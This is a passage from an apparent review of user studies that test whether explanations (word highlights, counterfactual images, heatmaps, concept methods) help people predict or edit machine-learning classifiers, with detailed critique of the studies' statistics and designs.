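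Neither experiment asked analysts to predict the model's score. An analyst can spot a stolen card from the delivery address without knowing what score the model would give, and she can also predict the score perfectly but make a mistake by following it, as people did with the overpriced three-bathroom apartment. The fraud studies are better evidence than any unit experiment about whether a company should show its analysts explanations, but they don't show whether those explanations helped the analysts understand the model.

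## Guessing and changing a fake-review detector's output

Someone who understands a model should be able to change its output as well as predict it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tested both skills with 173 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants guessed whether a model would classify a hotel review as fake, then edited the review to make the model less confident in its answer. None of the explanations tested significantly improved the guesses, but one made people much better at editing.

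### A task that people find hard

The reviews come from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), for which Ott, Choi and colleagues collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and paid Mechanical Turk workers to write 400 fake ones. Three students who judged 160 of these reviews were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the first did significantly better than chance. The collection later grew to include negative reviews, which people judged slightly more accurately (61%, against 57% for positive ones), according to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021).

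The two models that Arora and colleagues used were right 87.8% and 89.8% of the time. Models can do this well because the reviews contain patterns that people tend to miss. Ott and colleagues' best classifier treated "Chicago", "husband" and "luxury" as signs of a fake review and "bathroom", "location" and "small" as signs of a genuine one, and they suggest that liars find it hard to describe physical spaces. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials that teach people such patterns, for instance that fake reviews contain more superlatives.

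People are bad at spotting fake reviews, so prior knowledge gives them little advantage in predicting the model. If someone ignores the model and judges each review herself with 60% accuracy, and the model is right 90% of the time, their answers will match on about 58% of the reviews (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) had 80 workers per condition judge whether these reviews were fake, rather than predict a model's output. Explanations shown without the model's answer improved these judgments slightly.

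### Thirty reviews with live feedback

Each session lasted 90 minutes and covered 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Participants guessed the model's answer, then saw its actual answer and its confidence (the probability it assigned to that answer). They then had up to three minutes to try to change the model's answer by editing the review. The screen showed the new answer and confidence after each edit. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

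Participants had to preserve the experience described in the review. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add that the staff was unfriendly.

During training, the explanation groups also saw highlighted words after each guess. The highlights disappeared in the test, but participants could still see the detector's live answers and confidence. The control groups got the same live feedback without highlights. One test review followed every two training reviews, which made it easier to remember what the highlights had shown. Hase and Bansal's students, who saw all the examples before the test, had struggled to remember what they had seen.

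The simpler model was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Its highlights showed the actual weights. The other was BERT, a neural language model from 2018 that the researchers trained further on the reviews. They tested four kinds of explanation for it:

- LIME, which Hase and Bansal had also tested, highlighted words according to their weights.
- Integrated gradients highlighted words according to how BERT's output changes along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual review.
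- Student highlights came from a linear "student" model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT's answers on 13,700 other reviews. It gave the same answer as BERT for 88.2% of them.
- Student highlights with cue words added a list of the 20 words that pushed the student most strongly toward each answer.

With two control groups, this made seven groups. Six had 25 participants and one had 23.

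### Better editing without better guessing

The next table shows the average results. Confidence reductions are in percentage points, and simulation accuracy covers all 30 reviews.

| Model and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Confidence reduction in training | Confidence reduction in test | Answers flipped in training | Answers flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 8.2% | 15.0% |
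| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT, student highlights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| BERT, student highlights and cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 40.6% | 31.6% |

The BERT control group guessed about as well as people would have by judging the reviews themselves. Live feedback on 225 texts apparently taught them little about predicting the model. Feedback helped much more in the visual question-answering study, perhaps because each worker saw only one question. Each hotel review has a different mixture of words, and the fake positive ones average 116 words.

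The simulation scores may also understate what people learned, because they include guesses from the start of the session, before participants had seen many explanations. If the benefit of explanations grew steadily from zero to ten points over the 30 reviews, the reported gain would be the average, five points. For the linear model, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is −2.1 to 6.7 points, so a modest benefit is still possible.

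Participants saw no highlights during the test, so it gives better evidence of what they learned than the large editing gains during training. The estimates below come from the researchers' regression and compare each explanation with the control group for the same model.

| Explanation | Extra confidence reduction in test (95% interval) | Extra flipped answers in test (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
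| Linear, word weights | 2.9 points (−0.2 to 6.0) | 2.6 points (−3.2 to 8.4) |
| BERT, LIME | −2.9 points (−8.6 to 2.8) | −4.4 points (−12.5 to 3.7) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 1.0 points (−4.6 to 6.6) | 1.2 points (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| BERT, student highlights | 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7) | 7.3 points (−0.8 to 15.4) |
| BERT, student highlights and cue words | **14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9)** | **18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6)** |

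Only the version with cue words had a statistically significant effect. The researchers also describe the linear model's gain as significant at the 5% level, but the interval from their regression includes zero.

The cue words may have worked so well because the list never changed, which made it easier to remember than highlights on 20 different reviews. Participants still used the list in the test, when it was no longer on the screen. Cue words appeared in 18.2% of their insertions and 17.3% of their deletions.

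LIME failed even though participants paid attention to its highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time with LIME and 47% of the time with student highlights, compared with about 20% expected by chance for either method. But editing the words that LIME highlighted reduced BERT's confidence less.

### What a graded score can pick up

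An example with invented weights for the linear model shows how people can learn to edit without learning to predict. Positive weights count toward "fake", and one review's weights add up to 1.2. The model uses the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)) to convert this total into a 77% probability that the review is fake.

One participant has learned that "husband" is a sign of a fake review. She removes it, which lowers the total by 0.7 and the model's confidence from 77% to 62%. Another participant removes "fantastic", which has a weight of only 0.1, and confidence falls to 75%. Neither has flipped the answer, so both get the same right-or-wrong score, even though one reduced confidence by 15 points and the other by 2. If the first participant also removes "Chicago", which has a weight of 0.9, the probability falls to 40% and the answer flips. She could not have predicted the original answer from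 these two words alone, because it also depended on the weights of all the others.

Guessing the detector's output is so hard that most people score close to 50%, whether or not they have learned a few useful words. Researchers call this a floor effect, meaning that scores are too close to the lowest expected level to show much difference in knowledge. People may therefore have learned something even if their simulation accuracy is near chance.

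Graded scores also use more of the information in each answer. Suppose that confidence reductions follow a bell curve and that explanations shift the curve slightly. If 15% of edits flip the answer, a study that counts only flips needs about 2.3 times as many participants to detect the shift as one that uses graded scores. Even if half of the edits flip the answer, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

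In the linear model's test results, the gain in confidence reduction was 1.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 0.9 for the gain in flipped answers. For BERT with cue words, the figures were 5.0 and 4.6, so confidence reduction was barely the more sensitive measure. BERT's confidence may have stayed high until an edit flipped the answer, in which case the two scores would measure much the same thing. The effect of the cue words was also clear in flipped answers, even though a flip is a right-or-wrong outcome. Editing therefore probably showed a benefit that guessing missed mainly because the task changed, and less because the scale was finer.

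A study that uses a graded score can also fail to find a difference. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had 1,058 people guess the ages of faces in photographs and measured their errors in years. The researchers calculated that about 83 people per condition, making ten guesses each, would give them a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, but this calculation counted guesses instead of people. The average error was 8.4 years when participants saw a model's prediction and 8.0 years when they also saw a heatmap explaining it, and the difference was not significant.

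### Whether editing measures understanding

Lowering a model's confidence is a different skill from predicting its output. The participants with cue words flipped more than twice as many answers in the test as the control group, but their guesses were slightly less accurate. Live feedback continued during the test, so they could also succeed by trial and error, deleting a word and keeping the change if the confidence fell. The control groups flipped 12% to 15% of answers without seeing any explanation. A list of 40 words gives people good edits to try, even if they don't know how the model judges a whole review.

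Arora and colleagues respond that people may learn some associations between words and outputs without learning how they combine, and that editing can measure this partial knowledge. This seems right, but how useful the knowledge is depends on the purpose. To work out how spammers could evade its detector, a website needs to know which words change the output. But a hotel owner who wants to know whether the detector will flag a genuine review needs to predict the output, and the cue words didn't help participants do that.

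A test could come closer to measuring prediction by hiding the feedback and asking participants which of two edits would lower the detector's confidence more. They could then use what they know about individual words, but not trial and error.

### How the regression handled participants

Arora and colleagues randomly divided participants into five cohorts, each with its own test reviews, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single set of ten. Their regression allows for differences between cohorts, but the published equation has no term for differences between participants. They cite Chu and colleagues' regression as the model for theirs, but that regression had terms for both the person and the image. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations in a clinical setting, compared regressions with and without these terms and found that the analysis should include both terms.

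If the regression treated every edit as a separate observation, its intervals would be too narrow, because the edits are clustered by person. For example, if the correlation between one person's ten test edits were 0.2, the standard errors should be about 1.7 times as large (√(1 + 9 × 0.2)).

Participants probably differed a lot in how often they flipped the detector's answers. Those who saw the linear model's weights flipped 36.7% of answers in training, with an interval from 24.8% to 49.3%, or about 12 points on either side. With 500 independent edits, the margin would be about 4 points. The wider interval implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between edits by the same person.

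However, the published intervals suggest that the regression accounted for this. For the linear model's confidence reduction in training, the two groups' separate intervals imply a margin of about 2 points around the difference between the groups, but the regression's margin is about 6. This could happen if the researchers averaged each participant's results and ran the regression on one number per person. The paper has no appendix, and its description of the analysis doesn't settle the question.

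For the linear model, the gain in confidence reduction at test has a p-value of about 0.02 if calculated from the groups' separate intervals and about 0.07 if calculated from the regression. The regression's wider intervals are safer to use, so the evidence that word weights helped people edit without assistance is suggestive at best. The evidence for cue words is much stronger. That result would remain significant if the regression's intervals were twice as wide (p ≈ 0.01), and with the published intervals it easily passes a Bonferroni correction for the ten test comparisons.

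### Discarding edits that broke the rules

The researchers rejected submissions in which people had deleted half of the original words or changed the text too much. They then read the remaining edits and rejected those that changed the experience the guest described. Without such rules, anyone could fool the model by writing a new review. But explanations influence how people edit, so rejecting submissions afterwards can leave the groups no longer comparable.

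Rejecting participants who break the rules can bias the comparison between groups. Suppose explanations are useless and each group of 25 contains five determined participants who flip 40% of answers and 20 others who flip 10%, so both groups average 16%. The determined participants in the control group have no highlights to guide them, so they rewrite whole sentences and break the rules more often. If the researchers reject four of them but only one determined participant in the explanation group, the averages become 11% for the control group and 15% for the explanation group, and the explanations appear to help. The bias could also go the other way if cue words lead people to insert details that change the guest's experience.

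Arora and colleagues disqualified two participants from one group, but they don't report how many submissions they rejected in each group or whether the people reading the edits knew which group had written them. Those two participants could not account for the effect of the cue words. Even if both had come from the BERT control group and flipped every test answer, including them would raise that group's rate only from 12% to about 19%, still far below 32%. Selective rejection could more easily explain a difference as small as the linear model's. Software that blocks excessive deletions as people type would prevent some rejections, and inspectors who don't know which group wrote each edit could judge the rest without favoring any group.

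## Image explanations compared with plain example images

People can often work out what a model relies on by looking at many of its outputs side by side, so a more elaborate explanation method should have to beat a plain set of example images. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) gave 240 people either such a set or one of two newer kinds of image explanation. The plain images worked far better than one kind and about as well as the other. In other experiments, heatmaps clearly helped people predict a model's behavior. These results are compatible because the models relied on different features and some control groups could learn much more from their examples than others.

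### Two invented animals

Researchers rarely know exactly which features an image classifier uses, so they can't easily mark people's answers as right or wrong. Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by generating images of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal is made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs sits inward on a Peeky and outward on a Stretchy, except in a narrow middle range of positions where the image could show either animal.

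The researchers then added two biases. Animals that were clearly Peekies mostly had cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones. When the legs were ambiguous, Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies red. Background color and posture were unrelated to the type of animal. A network trained on these images classified 96.7% of them correctly. To find out what it had learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded its output. In the table, consistency measures, from 0 to 1, how reliably changing the attribute moved the network's score in a particular direction.

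| Attribute | Outputs flipped by changing it | Consistency | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 | relevant |
| Color of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 | relevant |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 | relevant |
| Background color | 2.6% | 0.01 | irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | irrelevant |

Participants watched tutorial videos and studied an explanation, then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network and gave their reasons. Some answers are more debatable than they appear in the table. For example, bending the animal flipped the output almost as often as changing its blocks did, but in no consistent direction, so calling posture relevant was an understandable mistake.

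Naming the attributes a model uses is a different skill from predicting its outputs, though the two are related. The legs are ambiguous in fewer than one image in ten, so someone who looked only at the legs could in principle predict more than 90% of the network's outputs. The same person would get only three of the five attributes right, no better than someone who called every attribute relevant. A participant could also know that color matters without knowing which color indicates which animal. Sixt and colleagues avoided asking participants to predict outputs because people had found this very hard in an earlier experiment with heatmaps.

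### Three ways to show fifty images

Every participant saw 50 images in ten rows of five:

- Plain examples appeared in columns sorted by the network's score, from "very certain Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain Stretchy".
- Counterfactual images used the same columns, but each row showed one animal changing gradually. The network was invertible, meaning that it could run backwards and turn altered internal values into a new image. The researchers could therefore raise or lower the score and generate an animal to match.
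- Concept explanations came from an algorithm that looks for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity. Each row showed five images with the region that matched a pattern highlighted.

The researchers first checked that the plain examples left room for improvement. In a preliminary study, 86% of the 43 participants remaining after exclusions recognized that the legs mattered, but only 49% recognized that color did (P < 0.0001). They then preregistered the main study and randomly assigned 80 people to each condition. The table shows the share of correct answers among the 192 participants they analyzed.

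| Attribute | Plain examples (71 people) | Counterfactual images (62) | Concept explanations (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Color | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The conditions differed significantly in a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by rank instead of by average (P < 0.001). In follow-up Wilcoxon tests with a Bonferroni correction, concept explanations did significantly worse than plain examples (P < 0.001), while counterfactual images did not differ significantly from plain examples (P = 0.441). Assuming each person's five answers are independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gain from counterfactual images is about −2 to 9 points, so a moderate benefit is possible.

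The overall average combines opposite effects. Counterfactual images helped people recognize the importance of the legs (P < 0.001) and color (P = 0.033), but made them worse at ruling out the background (P = 0.033). These comparisons were not preregistered, though the p-values are corrected for eight tests. The p-value for the legs looks too small, because the group sizes and percentages imply about 0.01 after correction, which is still significant.

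The mistakes about the background arose because the network also changed the background slightly when it generated new versions of an animal. The average change was 0.045, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one participants noticed the change in the background, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered, which accounts for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers.

Random answers would have scored 50%, so people with concept explanations did much worse than chance. They called the background relevant 81% of the time and color only 32% of the time. Many expected the algorithm to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and were unsure how to interpret a highlight that covered the whole animal. That explains their confusion, but not why they scored so far below chance. The patterns they saw were only weakly correlated with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34), so this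 result may not apply to better concept explanations.

Excluding participants may have biased the comparison in favor of the counterfactual images. Two researchers read the written answers and removed people who seemed to have misunderstood the task or copied the same text for every attribute. They removed 9 people from the group with plain examples, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If a confusing explanation causes some of the misunderstandings, removing those people makes the explanation look better than it is. If everyone they removed had scored 50%, the averages would have been 77.3% for plain examples and 76.7% for counterfactual images.

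### One score, five possible gains

Without the group that saw plain examples, the counterfactual images would have looked like a great success.

| Comparison for the counterfactual group's 84.5% | Score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Concept explanations | 32.2% | 52.3 points |
| Random answers | 50.0% | 34.5 points |
| Calling every attribute relevant | 60.0% | 24.5 points |
| Plain examples, preliminary study | 73.4% | 11.1 points |
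| Plain examples, main study | 80.8% | 3.7 points |

The last two rows show the same condition tested on different people. Block shape accounts for much of the gap, with 74% of answers correct in the preliminary study and 93% in the main one. A comparison with the preliminary group would probably have given a significant result in favor of counterfactual images, but Sixt and colleagues had stated in their preregistration that they would not use those data.

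*Two4Two* (2021) tested plain examples even earlier, using a version of the images with different biases. Of its 30 participants, 83% confirmed that the network used the position of the limbs and 43% found a color bias. All three samples suggest that plain examples reveal the main feature to most people and a color bias to about half, but the exact percentages vary too much for one study to use another's as its baseline.

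### Heatmaps of huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested forward simulation with heatmaps, often called saliency maps. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analyzed the answers of 723 who passed their checks, about 240 for each of three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves: the network was biased and judged by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
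- Leaves: the leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. The network seemed to use fine details such as veins and edges.
- Red foxes and kit foxes: the network often confused the two, and the aim was to understand why.

For the two animal tasks, the researchers balanced the images as Hase and Bansal had, with half of the network's answers wrong.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps made by different methods, and a baseline group saw the same images and outputs without maps. The eighth group saw maps of the areas that tend to catch a person's eye, computed without the network. This control tests whether a map helps merely by making people study the images more closely.

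In Colin and colleagues' experiment, participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times, with different images each time. They could refer to the five latest examples during each test, so unlike Hase and Bansal's students, they did not have to memorize them. Colin and colleagues also assigned different people to each condition because they thought learning effects could heavily bias Hase and Bansal's two-round design.

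The next table shows scores averaged over the three tests. Scores in bold are significantly higher than the score without maps, after a correction for comparing many groups.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching areas | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
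| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's outputs by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves. People who had seen five Grad-CAM maps predicted 78% of the outputs correctly, while people who had seen 15 examples without maps predicted 63%. For leaves, the significant gains were between 8 and 10 points. The best method differed between the tasks, perhaps because Grad-CAM highlights broad patches such as a snowy background, while Saliency marks fine detail such as the veins of a leaf.

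None of the maps significantly helped with foxes. The published test statistics imply enough spread that a single comparison between two groups of 30 could easily miss a gain of less than eight points. But the six methods together averaged about three points below the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8 to 1, so they probably didn't help much on average with these foxes.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because people shown maps of eye-catching areas sometimes scored below the baseline. The evidence for this is weak, since the maps changed accuracy by −3.0, +1.6 and −3.8 points in the three tasks, and the interval around the average loss of about 2 points includes zero. The results do show that having a map to look at isn't enough to produce a gain like Grad-CAM's.

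The researchers suspect that heatmaps fail for foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not which features it detects there. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the network responds to pointed ears or wide ones. The researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. A standard automated measure of how accurately the maps reflected the network did not explain the failure. Both findings rest on only three tasks, and foxes may be difficult for other reasons.

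### Reusing an old control group

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used the same design to test a method that shows people recurring patterns in the network's activity and marks where each one appears in an image. Participants who saw these explanations averaged 94.5% on huskies and wolves, 33 percentage points above the group without explanations. The comparison group's scores are identical to those in the earlier study in every session, so Fel and colleagues evidently reused that data.

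Ordinary differences between groups of crowdworkers are too small to explain a gain of 33 points. A gain of five or ten points would be harder to trust, because Sixt and colleagues' score for plain examples changed by seven points between samples.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited 465 participants from Prolific for a similar experiment with new control groups. They adapted the image sets and replaced the leaves with otters and beavers. Their method, also called VisionLogic, blurs parts of an image to check which ones support the features behind the network's answer. They compared it with CRAFT and the older method ACE. The table again shows average simulation accuracy.

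| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Map unrelated to the prediction | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

CRAFT now scored eight points below the baseline on huskies and wolves. The new control group can't be the main reason, because CRAFT's own score fell by 34 points. The images and participants were different, and a rival team produced the explanations. Geng's and Fel's teams both had an interest in the outcome, so an independent team should compare the two methods on the same images.

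VisionLogic added 17 points on huskies and wolves (p = 0.03). On otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report that it significantly beat ACE and CRAFT, but they don't report a significant advantage over no explanation. People without explanations already predicted 89% of the outputs correctly, so even a perfect explanation could have added only 11 points.

A high baseline also limits the "utility" score that all three papers report, which is accuracy with an explanation divided by accuracy without one. A perfect explanation would score 1.62 on the original huskies and wolves but only 1.12 on the otters and beavers. A method can therefore appear less useful only because the examples were more informative or the images were easier.

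The group without explanations scored highest for foxes, and nearly did in the first study. CRAFT and VisionLogic are both meant to show what the network detects as well as where, so the lack of information about what it detects is probably not the only reason heatmaps failed.

### Twelve similar photographs for every question

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), the control group had unusually good examples. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, all participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap for each example.

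People who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The paper doesn't give a confidence interval for the difference, but its test statistic implies one from about 0.1 to 11.1 points, so the heatmaps may have helped a good deal or hardly at all. Showing the network's numerical scores next to the examples had no significant effect.

Both groups would have scored higher by always predicting that the network would report the animal. It did so in 10 of the 14 test photographs, counting false alarms, so this rule would have scored 71%. The examples strongly hinted at the rule, since nine of every 12 were detections. The rule's higher score doesn't invalidate the comparison between the groups, but it suggests that neither understood the network well.

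The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features they thought the network used. Of the features listed by people who had seen maps, 84% were details such as parts or outlines of the animal, compared with 55% for people who hadn't. The rest were general properties such as the background or lighting. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may distract people from these properties, which can affect the output but are hard to highlight.

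### When an explanation adds to the examples

Plain examples work well when a feature visibly changes with the output. Almost everyone in the main Peeky and Stretchy study noticed the blocks, probably because the cubes and round shapes clustered at opposite ends of the grid. Color mattered mainly for ambiguous animals, and many Stretchies were blue. Most participants who expected every image to fit the rule missed the color bias. A row of counterfactual images makes such a bias easier to see because the other irrelevant attributes stay almost the same.

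A heatmap adds information when the features a model might be using are in different places, like a wolf and the snow behind it. It helps less when they overlap, like the color and shape of the same block. Even if the map marks the right place, people must be able to recognize the relevant feature there. They can recognize the peaks and valleys in the artificial curves that Baer and colleagues used, but they may not be able to tell apart the ears of two similar foxes.

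The measured gain also depends on how much the control group can learn. Colin and colleagues showed their control group 15 images in small batches, while Sixt and colleagues showed theirs 50 images sorted by the network's certainty. Neither study tested this, but if people had seen 50 huskies and wolves sorted by certainty, many would probably have noticed the snow without a map, and Grad-CAM's 21-point gain might have been much smaller.

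The studies also made different comparisons. In the heatmap experiments, people with maps saw the same examples as the control group, so the difference between the groups measures what the maps added. In the experiment with invented animals, the counterfactual images replaced the plain examples, so a designer with room for only one kind can use the result to choose between them. But people who saw both might have recognized the color bias from the counterfactual images and ruled out the background from the plain ones.

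Researchers still find that people given an explanation can do no better than people given none. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), which did not use images, randomly assigned people to no explanation, feature-importance scores, counterfactuals that gave a single value or counterfactuals that gave a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model. Showing that ranges work better than single values would require a direct comparison, because one method can narrowly reach significance and another narrowly miss it even if their effects are almost the same.

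## Heatmaps of known accuracy in a preregistered study of 200 people

When a heatmap doesn't help people predict a network, it may be hard to interpret, or it may highlight the wrong place. With a real network, researchers can seldom tell which is true. Baer and colleagues invented both the rule and the heatmaps, so they knew how accurate each heatmap was. People who saw badly misplaced heatmaps scored close to chance. It is still unclear whether slightly misplaced heatmaps do harm, because the scores of people who saw accurate heatmaps varied much more than the researchers had assumed when they chose the sample size.

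### A peak or valley hidden in noise

Participants saw a curve made of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would put it in Class A or Class B. The researchers started each curve with a random walk, in which every point differs from the previous one by a small random step. They then added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 points wide, at a random position. They generated the curves with *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package Baer wrote for testing explanations on artificial data.

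The added peak was 1 unit high, while the background typically drifted by about 0.8 units over 30 points. The background could therefore produce other peaks and valleys about as large as the added peak, and the heatmap was supposed to show people which one to look at.

Fully correct heatmaps highlighted the 30 points of the added peak or valley. For heatmaps that were 85%, 70% or 55% correct, the researchers shifted the highlighted region left or right by about 5, 9 or 14 points, so that it covered only that share of the peak or valley and some of the background beside it. They gave all the heatmaps the same amount of noise and smoothing so that the less accurate ones looked just as convincing.

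A heatmap can overlap the right feature without showing whether it is a peak or a valley. If it highlights only one side of the feature, people see a slope, and a rising slope could be the left side of a peak or the right side of a valley. The researchers shifted the highlight in a random direction, so the slope alone doesn't reveal the class. The study didn't test whether this confused people, but it would explain why a heatmap that was 55% correct was nearly useless.

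The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to the four levels of correctness, about 50 to each. Before assigning people to groups, they screened out anyone who failed a comprehension check twice, so the screening could not make the groups differ. Participants completed 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, and saw heatmaps in both. The curves didn't represent anything, so prior knowledge could not help. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would score 50%.

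### A loss not found and a loss ruled out

Average simulation accuracy was 69.0% when the heatmaps were fully correct, 62.5% when they were 85% correct, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The researchers had planned five comparisons and ran two tests on each.

| Comparison | Loss of accuracy (95% interval) | p, test for any loss | p, test for a loss under 10 points | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
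| 85% against 100% | 6.6 points (−1.7 to 14.8) | .059 | .206 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | 14.6 points (7.0 to 22.2) | .0001 | .886 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | 16.5 points (9.0 to 24.0) | .00002 | .956 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | 8.1 points (1.9 to 14.2) | .006 | .267 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | 1.9 points (−3.2 to 7.0) | .232 | .001 | No meaningful difference |

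The first test is an ordinary significance test, but one-tailed to detect only a loss, so a loss is significant at about 1.645 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Lakens points out in *Equivalence Tests* (2017) that researchers often wrongly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence. Of these, 59 claimed it because a test for a difference was not significant.

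The second test, a non-inferiority test, starts from the opposite assumption, that the worse heatmaps lower people's accuracy by at least ten points, or two extra mistakes in 20 trials. It then checks whether the data make such a large loss implausible. The researchers decided in advance that a loss of ten points, called the margin, would matter.

Neither the comparison between 55% and 70% correctness nor the one between 85% and 100% found a significant loss, but only the first gives any reason to think that a large loss is absent. In the first, the observed loss was 1.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. A ten-point loss is about 3.1 standard errors away from that, so the researchers could rule it out. In the second, the observed loss was 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 4.2. Zero is 1.6 standard errors away and ten points is only 0.8 away, so the data are compatible both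 with no loss and with a loss larger than the ten-point margin.

The verdict "meaningful reduction" means that the loss was significant and that a loss of ten points couldn't be ruled out, so the true loss may be smaller than ten points. For 70% against 85%, the interval goes down to 1.9 points, which is less than half a mistake in 20 trials. The researchers didn't correct for making five comparisons, but all three significant losses would also pass a Bonferroni correction.

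### Little accuracy left to lose

People with 70% correct heatmaps scored only 4.4 points above guessing. People with 55% correct heatmaps could therefore score at most 4.4 points lower than that group, unless the heatmaps pushed them below 50%. This almost guaranteed that the study would rule out a ten-point loss.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a new drug is about as good as an old one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, warn that such a trial can succeed because neither drug works, and that researchers can't detect this without an untreated group. They also describe a common way to choose the margin, which is to require the new drug to keep half of the old one's advantage over a placebo. If we treat guessing as the placebo, a ten-point margin allows a loss of slightly more than half of the 19-point advantage that fully correct heatmaps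 had. But the 70% heatmaps had an advantage over guessing of less than half the margin.

This also weakens the case for a threshold. Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding breaks down somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness and that further errors make little difference. But the average fell by 6.6 points from 100% to 85% and by 8.1 from 85% to 70%, which looks just as much like a steady decline that stopped when people were nearly guessing. They acknowledge that the two drops are similar and propose testing more levels between 70% and 100%.

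### Planned and achieved power

Baer and colleagues planned the study on the assumption that scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With 50 people per group, the study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 8.6 points in a one-tailed test, and an 89% chance of ruling out a ten-point loss if the true loss is close to zero.

| Heatmap correctness | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation if everyone were equally good | Correlation between one person's answers |
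|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.7 points | 10.3 points | 0.22 |
| 85% | 17.9 points | 10.8 points | 0.09 |
| 70% | 13.1 points | 11.1 points | 0.02 |
| 55% | 12.5 points | 11.2 points | 0.01 |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages and standard deviations, assuming all test curves were equally difficult. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, people's scores differed only slightly more than they would by chance. With fully correct heatmaps, the correlation was more than four times the 0.05 assumed in the loan example.

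The plan was almost exactly right on average, because the four variances combine to a standard deviation of 17.4 points. But the scores varied more than planned with the best heatmaps and less with the worst ones. For the comparison between 85% and 100%, the smallest detectable loss was

(1.645 + 0.84) × √(0.237² ÷ 51 + 0.179² ÷ 51) = 0.103

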